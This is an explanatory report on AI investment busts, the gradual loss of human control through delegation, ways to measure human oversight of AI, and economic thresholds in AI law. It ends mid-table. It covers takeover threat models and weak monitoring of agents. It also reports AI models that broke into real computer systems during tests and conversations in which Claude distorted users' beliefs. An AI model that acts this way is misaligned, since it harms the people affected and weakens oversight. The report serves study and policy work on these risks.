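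| Dot-com crash | The Nasdaq index fell by 78% from 2000 to 2002 | Internet users rose from about 400 million in 2000 to 1 billion in 2005 |
| First AI funding drought, 1970s | British and American governments cut research funding | Progress slowed until interest revived around 1980 |
| Second AI funding drought, from about 1987 | The market for specialized AI computers collapsed | Small groups kept working on neural networks, which succeeded on a large scale only in 2012 |

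British railway companies kept building after the crash partly because shareholders had bought their shares in installments and still owed the rest. AI companies' long contracts for computing could have a similar effect, as long as the companies can pay.

A bust caused by debt would probably resemble the railway and dot-com crashes more than past AI winters. The models would still work, and customers who found them useful would still want them. But railway tracks and fiber-optic cables last for decades, while AI chips may be useful for only three to six years. According to FactSet, chips and other computing equipment will make up about 60% of the big cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026, up from about 43% in 2022. Developers could carry on with their existing chips after a short bust, but after ten years without investment they would have very few worth running.

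If models stopped improving, the AI winters would be the better comparison. But those winters only delayed AI, and researchers developed some of the methods behind today's models while funding was scarce.

### Does a delay reduce the risk?

Todd expects that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI progress considerably. He has suggested that if AI shares halved, he might push back his estimate for transformative AI by a couple of years, but wouldn't greatly change his view of how much money and effort AI safety deserves. He notes that share prices can crash without much fall in investment, although this has become less likely now that companies borrow more to build data centers.

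Others expect a bust to change very little. A commenter on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that people would keep using AI, larger companies would buy the ones that failed, and researchers would find work elsewhere. If so, the total risk would stay about the same, but much of it would come later.

This is a good reason not to assume that a delay alone reduces risk. But a delay can reduce risk if people learn to make AI safer in the meantime. In this invented example, dangerous AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived on the original schedule, and a bust delays it by three years.

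| What people do during the delay | Chance of catastrophe when dangerous AI arrives |
|---|---|
| Safety research cuts the risk by 15% a year | 12% |
| Safety research makes no progress | 20% |
| Safety teams shrink and a less careful developer takes the lead | 25% |

To use the time well, researchers would need to find better ways to test and control models, and governments would need to build the expertise to check their work. Some campaigners see a bust as a chance to regulate a weakened industry. But a bust could make all of this harder, because people who had warned about powerful AI would look foolish and officials might turn to other problems.

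The end of a bust could be especially dangerous. Suppose that for three years, algorithms double in efficiency annually, which is slower than today, and chips become 30% more cost-effective annually. When investors return, the same money would buy about 18 times as much effective computing as before. Developers could then make several years' worth of progress very quickly, leaving safety researchers and governments less time to react than if investment had never stopped.

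The best way to prepare for a bust also depends on where a safety funder keeps its money. A foundation that holds AI shares gets richer if AI advances quickly, which may be when it most needs to spend. But in a bust it would lose money just as skilled researchers were looking for work and computing was cheap. If it kept a few years' budget in safer assets, it could still hire those researchers.

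## Can figures on delegation measure a gradual loss of human control?

Delegation means letting an AI carry out a task or make a decision, rather than advise a person who does. Figures on delegation can show how much an organization depends on AI and whether its staff still catch the AI's mistakes, but nobody knows how much delegation would be too much for a whole society. That question would remain even if an investment bust stopped AI from improving, because organizations could keep handing work to the models they already have.

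### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Most scenarios of AI takeover involve a system that seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without one. In outline:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People steer these institutions on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply by being needed. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers.
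3. If AI does this work better or more cheaply, institutions need people less, and ignoring what people want costs them less.
4. Competition pushes everyone to hand over more. A company that insists on human approval for each decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and governments fear falling behind other countries.
5. A loss of influence in one area weakens the defenses in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against rules that would protect them.
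6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may be unable to reverse this.

The closest existing example is a "rentier state", whose government is funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes. Such a government depends less on its citizens' work, so it has less reason to give them a say. Even a dictator with oil needs human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, but AI could remove that limit too.

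People might not notice the change in their own finances. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but make a shrinking share of economic decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford basic goods because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. GDP could grow quickly in either case, so strong growth would not rule out either one.

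### Why adoption is part of the harm

Gradual disempowerment happens through adoption, whereas a cyberattack needs only one capable model. If the staff of a tax office go on strike today, the government has to negotiate with them. Once AI does their work, a strike puts very little pressure on the government. The staff have lost influence even if the AI never makes a mistake and is no more capable than it was a year earlier.

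A direct measure of this harm has to show what people have stopped doing and whether they could start again. Adoption rates and AI revenue show neither, so they are still poor measures of it.

### What a direct measure would count

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes similar measures for AI developers, including AI's involvement in significant decisions. The definitions below are simple enough for a single department to use.

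| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Full handover | Tasks the AI does from start to finish ÷ all tasks |
| Unreviewed decisions | AI decisions that take effect before anyone checks them ÷ all decisions |
| Overrule rate | AI decisions that reviewers change ÷ AI decisions they review |
| Catch rate | Planted errors that reviewers find ÷ planted errors |
| Capacity without AI | Work the current staff could do with the AI switched off ÷ normal workload |
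| Take-back time | Extra staff needed to do without AI ÷ staff the department can hire and train each month |
| Labor's share | Pay ÷ total income (for a department, pay ÷ running costs) |

The catch rate is necessary because a low overrule rate is ambiguous. Reviewers may rarely overrule an AI because it is usually right or because they have stopped reading carefully. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, recommends planting flawed proposals to see whether reviewers catch them. US airports already test security officers in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray screens.

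In an invented example, an insurer's claims department decides 10,000 claims a month. Without AI, one person can decide 200 a month, so the department would need 50 people. Over a year, its staff falls from 40 to 12. Each employee costs $6,000 a month, and the department can hire and train four new people a month.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Full handover | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) | 7,000 of 10,000 (70%) |
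| AI decisions that staff review | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Unreviewed decisions | 500 of 10,000 (5%) | 6,000 of 10,000 (60%) |
| Overrule rate | 150 of 1,500 (10%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| Catch rate | 40 of 50 (80%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Capacity without AI | 8,000 of 10,000 (80%) | 2,400 of 10,000 (24%) |
| Take-back time | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 months | 38 ÷ 4 = 9.5 months |
| Labor's share of costs | $240,000 of $250,000 (96%) | $72,000 of $100,000 (72%) |

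If the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, dividing the overrule rate by the catch rate gives the AI's error rate, which fell from 12.5% to about 6.7%. The AI became almost twice as accurate, but the overrule rate fell by four fifths, which makes it look five times as accurate. Staff also reviewed fewer decisions and missed a larger share of the errors in them, so the number of wrong AI decisions that took effect rose from about 100 a month to nearly 450.

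The department also costs 60% less to run, so its managers may see the year as a success, and competing insurers will feel pressure to do the same.

### How much users delegate to Claude

Anthropic publishes the most detailed data on delegation. In the June report of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if Claude does a task with little or no input from the user. This includes one-off instructions, such as translating a document, and requests that the user then refines, such as editing an email and making it more casual. A person may still check every word of the result, so the automation share is closer to a measure of how often users hand over whole tasks than of how often decisions go unreviewed.

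In its September 2025 report, Anthropic found that 77% of business use through its programming interface was automated, compared with about half of use in the Claude app. The trend since then has been mixed. Anthropic (2026) found in February that collaborative use, in which Claude works with the user, had risen slightly in both the programming interface and the app.

The June report adds a rating of how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than other conversations with Claude. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more within the same kind of task. Producing a blog post, for example, took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the ordinary app and a single prompt in Claude Code. The gap persisted when the same model did the work, so a product's design can increase delegation even if the model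 becomes no more capable.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users were still supervising, but had switched from approving each action to intervening when something went wrong.

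That is plausible, but the study doesn't report what share of errors these users caught, so it can't show whether they noticed the ones that mattered. Having users approve every step isn't necessarily better oversight. Resilient Cyber cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests, and Willison warns of "confirmation fatigue", in which people click OK without thinking.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest turns (the top 0.1%) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. An average would not have shown this change. The increase was steady and did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that growing trust or more ambitious projects contributed. This is some evidence that delegation can grow without better models.

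Anthropic also had Claude rate nearly a million actions by customers' agents. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending a customer an email. People were less often involved in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%). The low share of irreversible actions is weak evidence that handing a whole function to AI can be reversed. The claims department could correct any single payment within minutes but would need nine and a half months to replace the AI.

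### Delegation inside AI companies

Developers have probably delegated more than most of their customers. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. They take this as a sign that important decisions are passing to AI. But people still supervise AI-led work and approve the results, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that people still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model.

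Pistillo and colleagues' evidence on human review is more worrying. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people examine around 50 of them. By the researchers' calculation, people review no more than about one record in a million on the company's main internal platform. This counts only dedicated safety reviews, and engineers may see more of the work in their own jobs. But if one incident produced 5,000 serious flags, a team reviewing 50 a week would need almost two years to review them all.

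An agent can keep running for hours even when a person quickly starts reviewing its behavior. In one incident at OpenAI, software flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

### Conversations that distort people's judgment

Delegation can also weaken a person's control over their own life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments or lead them to act against their own values. For example, some users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent its messages word for word.

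Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases daily. Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

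About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who gave ratings could explain this. Users rated the conversations with this potential more favorably than average. A company that trains its models to please users may therefore encourage such conversations, much as competition encourages companies to hand over more work to AI.

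Sharma and colleagues don't count deference or lost skills as disempowerment in themselves. Someone who navigates by GPS and has forgotten how to use the stars can still go where they want. The study therefore measures a different harm from the one in the claims department, where lost skills make the change hard to reverse.

### The seller collects the data

All three sets of figures on Claude's users come from Anthropic, which sells Claude and benefits if customers believe that its agents can work alone and that people supervise them safely. Anthropic decides which measures to publish, and outsiders can't check the conversations because they are private. Claude also did most of the classification. In the disempowerment study, more than 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a person's, but that is a loose test on a scale with only four levels.

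Some of the findings are unflattering to Anthropic, which makes deliberate bias less likely. *Who's in Charge?* has four authors, two of whom work outside the company and also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

A bigger problem is that the data are incomplete. Software work accounts for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample, and Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff check the results later. OpenAI's published records don't fill the gap either. Chatterji and colleagues report messages, active users and tokens, none of which shows who made a decision or whether anyone reviewed it.

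Employers could calculate most of the measures from their own records, whichever AI they used. Outside auditors could plant the errors, much as US medical laboratories must already test samples whose results only the examiners know.

### Does delegation reduce people's power?

Delegation often makes people more powerful. A small charity that can't afford an accountant gains control of its finances when an AI keeps its books. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. Tom Davidson goes further in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that refusing to hand decisions to AI that reliably serves human interests could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

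These are good reasons not to treat full handover as harmful in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate while keeping the ability to change the rules, and that permanent disempowerment also requires them to have no realistic way to regain their influence. People's capacity to do the work without AI, and the time they would need to take it back, therefore deserve more weight than the amount of work AI does.

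A gain for the person who delegates can be a loss for others. The insurer's managers gained power when they replaced 28 people, but those people lost the ability to bargain with them. In the survey for Anthropic's June report, the people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. They also said they were learning as much as other users, although Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't rule out a loss of skills. The survey covered about 9,700 regular Claude users, so it missed people who had lost work to someone else's AI.

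Another reason for doubt is that labor's share of US GDP stayed at around 60% for over a century, even as electrification and computers spread. Kulveit and colleagues note this but argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest, whereas AI may be able to do the rest as well. Figures on income shares and employment don't yet confirm this prediction.

Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power even if wages disappeared, because people would still own the companies and computers, and governments could tax AI's earnings. He expects power to become concentrated in a small group instead. Kulveit and colleagues answer that relying on government payments would leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes. Davidson's objection is strong against the claim that all people would be disempowered, but the majority, who own few assets,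 could still lose power. Labor's share of income would fall whether everyone lost power or a small group gained it, so distinguishing these outcomes would require data on who owns AI companies and who can overrule their systems.

### What level is dangerous?

Kulveit and colleagues list the point at which human influence becomes "critically compromised" as an open research question. Similarly, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported several measures of AI's role in its research but has not proposed levels at which they would trigger limits.

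A single organization can set a reasonable threshold without answering the larger question. It becomes dangerously dependent when:

take-back time > time it can manage without the AI

If the insurer can survive three months of disruption, it was safe last year, when its take-back time was 2.5 months, but it is not safe now. A hospital might set the limit at a few hours for emergency care and several months for billing.

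This threshold can't simply be added up across companies to get one for the whole economy. The insurer assumed it could hire four people a month, but if all its competitors tried to rebuild their departments at once, it might find only one a month and would then need more than three years to rebuild its own. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop training for jobs they think AI will take, so the supply of replacements could shrink before AI does the work.

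### Would the figures warn in time?

Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment would give people time to see what was going wrong, and that they could use powerful AI to help fix it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that gradual scenarios underestimate resistance because they include feedback that makes the risk worse, but not the protests, political movements and conflicts that could slow or reverse disempowerment.

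But people can only resist a change they notice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice small reductions in human control until they have already ceded authority. Workers who lose their jobs will notice immediately, but nobody will see a fall in the catch rate unless someone tests for it.

The claims department example shows how quickly the chance to reverse course can pass. The department needs at least 38 staff to recover within the three-month limit. If it cuts jobs steadily from 40 to 12 over a year, it falls below 38 within the first month. An annual survey would reveal this 11 months later, when the department had a quarter of the staff it needed. A figure published after two months would reveal it while the department still had about 35 staff and could recover in less than four months.

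Some measures also give earlier warning than others. By the end of the year, 60% of the department's decisions took effect without review, but pay still made up 72% of its costs. Labor's share is the easiest of these measures to find in national statistics, but probably the last to show a loss of control. Unreviewed decisions and catch rates would change sooner, though few organizations publish them.

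At AI developers, even quarterly figures might be too slow. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of the work at Anthropic to leading a quarter of it. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading developers expect AI to be able to develop its own successors without people by 2027 or 2028.

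## Can economic signals tell policymakers and advocates when to act?

Lawmakers already use revenue and user numbers to decide which AI companies must follow certain rules, but these figures are poor indicators of when AI becomes dangerous. Job losses and rising bills can increase public support for regulation, but the main US government actions on AI in 2026 seem to have been responses to what models could do, or had already done, more than to any economic statistic.

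### Economic thresholds already in law

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, combines a computing test with a revenue test. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but only large ones must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models.

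Revenue is used here as a proxy for a company's ability to pay for these duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, explains that the heavier duties fall on companies with more resources. It also shows that the threshold was partly a compromise, since legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. Under the law, officials who review its definitions should favor ones that are simple, that outsiders can check, and that let a company know early whether it is covered. Revenue meets all three criteria better than a test of dangerous capabilities would.

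But a company can have a lot of money and no revenue. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion, for example, even though it had promised not to sell anything yet. If a company like that trained a frontier model, it would not have to report on the risks of internal use, even though it would be using the model only internally.

Using the previous calendar year's revenue also makes the test late. A comment on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* puts Anthropic's run rate at $1 billion in January 2025. If revenue grew steadily from the $100 million run rate of October 2023, Anthropic's 2024 revenue was roughly $450 million. If the test had applied in 2025, Anthropic would have narrowly avoided meeting it all year, even as the company's run rate rose to $9 billion and it released Claude Code and Opus 4.5.

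California's legislators knew the test was imperfect and acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. According to the committee's analysis, the department could propose criteria based on capability.

New York has moved in the other direction, from a spending test to a revenue test. The original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*). She signed an amended version on March 27, 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), which uses California's revenue test instead (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). A company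 that spends $200 million on training but sells nothing would no longer count as large.

Under the EU AI Act, the number of business users can help determine whether a general-purpose model faces extra duties. The European Commission can impose these duties by classifying the model as posing "systemic risk". Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including capability tests and the model's impact on the European market. The Act presumes that this impact is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

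This number is a proxy for how far a model's faults could spread. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, give the example of a chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it. The effect on each user may be tiny, but a popular chatbot could shift public opinion even if it isn't especially advanced. They think such harms are almost certainly happening already, but that wide use alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

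A count of business users misses a dangerous model that has few customers. It can also be a poor measure of use, because one business may build the model into an app with a million users while another signs up and never opens it. Röttger and colleagues propose that providers report each month how many people use each model. They prefer to base the reporting requirement on user numbers rather than revenue, since even a small company may serve many people.

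### Profits as a share of the world economy

The Windfall Clause is a proposed agreement, not a law. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The share rises with the company's profits, like an income tax, but the brackets are fractions of world output:

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket that the company donates |
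|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest, or $488 billion in total.

Profits on this scale serve as a proxy for an AI breakthrough that transforms the economy. The upper brackets are good proxies, since it is hard to see how an ordinary business could earn 1% of world output. The lower brackets are less reliable because a company can reach them without such a breakthrough. The oil company Saudi Aramco, for example, earned about $160 billion in 2022, more than 0.1% of world output.

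Payments under the clause would start too late to warn of danger. They would begin when a company's profit reached $120 billion, or 0.1% of world output, which is now roughly $120 trillion. If Anthropic and OpenAI were one company with no costs, it would owe only about $110 million on their combined run rate of $131 billion. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a race between developers and assumes that no company can earn windfall profits without risking disaster. On that assumption, the company takes the risk before anyone receives a donation.

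### Why some problems are easier to act on

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why governments suddenly act on issues they have ignored for years. Officials have to recognize a problem at a time when someone has a workable proposal ready and the political mood favors action. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. Windows usually close quickly, because officials move on to something else or decide that they have done enough.

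Statistics can help create an opportunity for policy change by showing officials that a problem exists or is getting worse. Economic figures have a clear advantage over AI test scores. A family notices if its electricity bill rises by $20 a month, and most people know what it means when a neighbor loses a job or a pension fund loses a tenth of its value. They have no comparable experience of an AI's time horizon doubling from 20 hours to 40. Governments also already have agencies, committees and laws that deal with unemployment, electricity prices and financial markets, but it may be unclear who is responsible for responding to a worrying test result.

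A figure can be easy to understand but still be a poor measure of danger. A new data center may raise nearby power bills, for example, whether it is training a dangerous model or generating advertisements.

### Are young workers losing jobs to AI?

The best-known labor-market evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of experienced workers in the exposed jobs was stable. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) reported that the gap had widened to 19%.

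A 19% gap could arise if employment fell by 6% in exposed jobs and rose by 16% in the others, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that, across all ages, employment in highly exposed occupations grew by 0.1% in the year to July, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed ones.

Economists disagree about the cause. Fortune (2026) lists several rival explanations, including interest rates, remote work and overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic. Timing is a problem for the AI explanation, as it was for productivity. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, notes that other researchers found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only that November. Chandar (2026) described the payroll results as "Correlations, not causal" in July slides titled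 *AI and Labor Market Trends*.

Some of the rival explanations also fit the evidence poorly. The 2025 results held up when the analysis excluded technology companies or jobs that people can do remotely, and the analysis accounted for shocks that affected whole firms. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

Other data show less damage. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a government household survey to study unemployment from June to August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The result was the same when the sample included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking.

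These findings can both be right. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which lowers employment in exposed jobs without raising unemployment. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that companies had reduced permanent hiring of young people more in exposed jobs than in others. But fewer people were also leaving their jobs, and total employment at companies that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

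Call centers are a clearer case of jobs disappearing. Revelio Labs (October 2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, reported that employment had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Yet the Philippine industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times (November 2026), in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*

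The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* suggests that certain groups of workers can serve as a leading indicator of employment in the wider economy. That is plausible, but it doesn't make them a leading indicator of catastrophe. A cheap, reliable chatbot can replace call-center staff whether or not dangerous AI is near, so these job losses are probably about equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

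### What the public thinks

Many people are worried about AI even though few have lost jobs to it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. It also cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

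Advocates may therefore not need to wait for mass unemployment to find public support. But polls about AI alone don't show whether voters care about it more than about prices or health care. Opinion also differs between countries, which could make an international agreement harder to reach. The 32-country survey *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, by the polling company Ipsos, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

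### What moved the US government in 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then let the company restore them on July 1. OpenAI also limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026).

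These actions were probably a response to what Anthropic's models could do, not to the surge in its revenue shortly before. The department singled out particular models rather than the company's whole business, and no economic statistic could explain why it allowed them back 19 days later. Outsiders can't confirm this explanation because the administration has refused to release information about its testing framework, as The Information reported in November.

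The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI), which companies signed on September 29, looks more like a response to incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases, disclosed between July 30 and September 9, in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during tests. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These measures might catch another break-in but would not help people who had lost their jobs. Still, officials may have started work on the accord before the incidents became public, so the order of events is only moderate evidence that the incidents prompted it.

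Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. Sanders had warned about both mass job losses and human extinction. His warning about jobs was a forecast, not a response to published unemployment figures, and the bill bans AI based on what it can do.

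| Action | What it targeted | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls, June | Two particular models | Capability |
| White House accord, September | Companies' internal controls | Incidents |
| Sanders-Casar bill, September (not law) | Superintelligent AI and its precursors | Expected capability, with fears about jobs |

The three cases show that a government can act on advanced AI without waiting for job losses or faster productivity growth, but they come from one country and can't establish a general rule.

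AI's economic success can also make officials more reluctant to regulate the industry, which has more money for lobbying and more jobs to offer as it grows. Some campaigners therefore think their best opportunity will come if the industry fails.

### Campaigning after a crash

*We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, an April 2025 post by the campaigner Remmelt, argues that a crash would leave AI companies short of money and their executives too distracted to resist new rules. Journalists would turn against the companies, and the public would be angry about the wasted money and the harm already done. Campaigners could then win restrictions that powerful companies would normally block.

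Remmelt prefers this to waiting for a "warning shot", meaning an accident or near-disaster that convinces people AI is dangerous. Nobody knows when one will happen, and AI may already be very powerful by the time a convincing one does. The industry could also use such an event to raise money for supposedly safer models, and governments don't always respond sensibly to disasters. A crash might come earlier, while companies are weak and before many people have died.

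Remmelt thinks AI safety groups are badly placed to use the opportunity. Many of their members advise companies and governments on the assumption that AI will soon be extremely capable, an assumption few people would believe after a crash. The groups also have little experience with civil disobedience or with building coalitions with groups unlike themselves. Remmelt would instead fund a separate movement led by experienced organizers.

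The first comment under the post complained that it gave no plan. Remmelt promised one later, but the objection matters because an opportunity to act is of little use to people without a proposal. A commenter on *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* was more specific and suggested using the lull in lobbying to pass measures that campaigners already supported, such as controls on large models and international treaties.

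Another commenter on Remmelt's post expected a fall in share prices to cause little public outrage, because the investors who lost money would have known the risks. Remmelt replied that artists, privacy campaigners and parents of children targeted by deepfakes were already angry. Their anger makes a coalition possible, but it doesn't explain why the fall would give these groups much more influence.

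History suggests that a crash leads to laws about whatever people blame for it. After the dot-com crash and the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which dealt with company accounts and auditors rather than the internet.

Campaigners would also have to decide what counts as a crash. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* records a wager of $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, to be settled by revenue thresholds. In early 2026 a commenter calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic had both passed their thresholds, so by that measure there had been no crash. The result could be different under a definition based on share prices, since Chinese AI shares fell by 40% later that year.

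The events of 2026 count somewhat against the strategy, because officials acted even though the industry was growing. But they also give some support to Remmelt's doubts about warning shots, because voluntary commitments rather than a law followed the break-ins.

### The risks of relying on economic complaints

People who are angry about jobs or bills will reasonably want the government to fix those problems. The usual remedies would do little about a dangerous model that a developer keeps for internal use:

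| Complaint | Likely remedy | Effect on the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Retraining, or a tax on replacing workers with AI | Little or none |
| Higher power bills | Data centers pay for new power plants | Computing becomes slightly more expensive |
| Losses on AI shares | Stricter financial reporting | The public learns more about spending, but not about what the model can do |

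A tax on replacing workers could even give a developer another reason to use its best model for research rather than sell it.

Some remedies do serve both purposes. Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, notes that Sanders, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Eliezer Yudkowsky all support a moratorium on building data centers. A moratorium could hold down power bills and slow the growth of computing power, although developers might build in other countries instead.

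Scherer's article also shows how fragile such an alliance could be. Scherer wants policymakers to confront the AI industry but rejects warnings of both mass unemployment and extinction, and thinks policymakers who believe an AI revolution is imminent let the industry set the terms of the debate. The argument relies partly on the claim that language models are too unreliable to replace many workers. That claim is increasingly out of date, since by November 2026 the best model could complete 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

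The criticism of Sanders's evidence is stronger. In a report, the senator warned that AI could replace up to 97 million jobs in ten years. According to Scherer, the figure came from asking ChatGPT to analyze job descriptions. Using a weak number makes it easier for opponents to dismiss everything else a campaigner says.

Even an accurate statistic can weaken a campaign's case if it later improves. Suppose a campaign presents graduate unemployment as proof that AI is out of control. If interest rates fall and companies start hiring again, the campaign loses its evidence, even though the models may have become more dangerous. Clark compared a similar mistake to the story of Chicken Little, who claimed that the sky was falling. Campaigners can reduce this risk by treating job losses as a separate harm that deserves its own response.

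Waiting for clear economic evidence could be worse still. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors first published their payroll results in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out, and economists were still arguing about them a year later. Even after economists agree, legislators will need time to act. SB 53 took almost nine months from its introduction to its signing. New York's amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, about nine months after Hochul signed it. If a law were introduced as soon as economists agreed and each stage took nine months, it would take effect 18 months later. If the time horizon of the leading models kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time.

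### Preparing proposals in advance

Advocates can't control when a chance to pass policy arises, but they can shorten the time they take to respond. In an invented example, public anger after an AI accident lasts six months, drafting a bill and finding supporters takes 12 months, and passing it takes five. Advocates would need to do most of the drafting and recruiting before the accident to pass the bill while the anger lasts.

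| | Bill ready to introduce | Earliest it could pass | Window closes |
|---|---|---|---|
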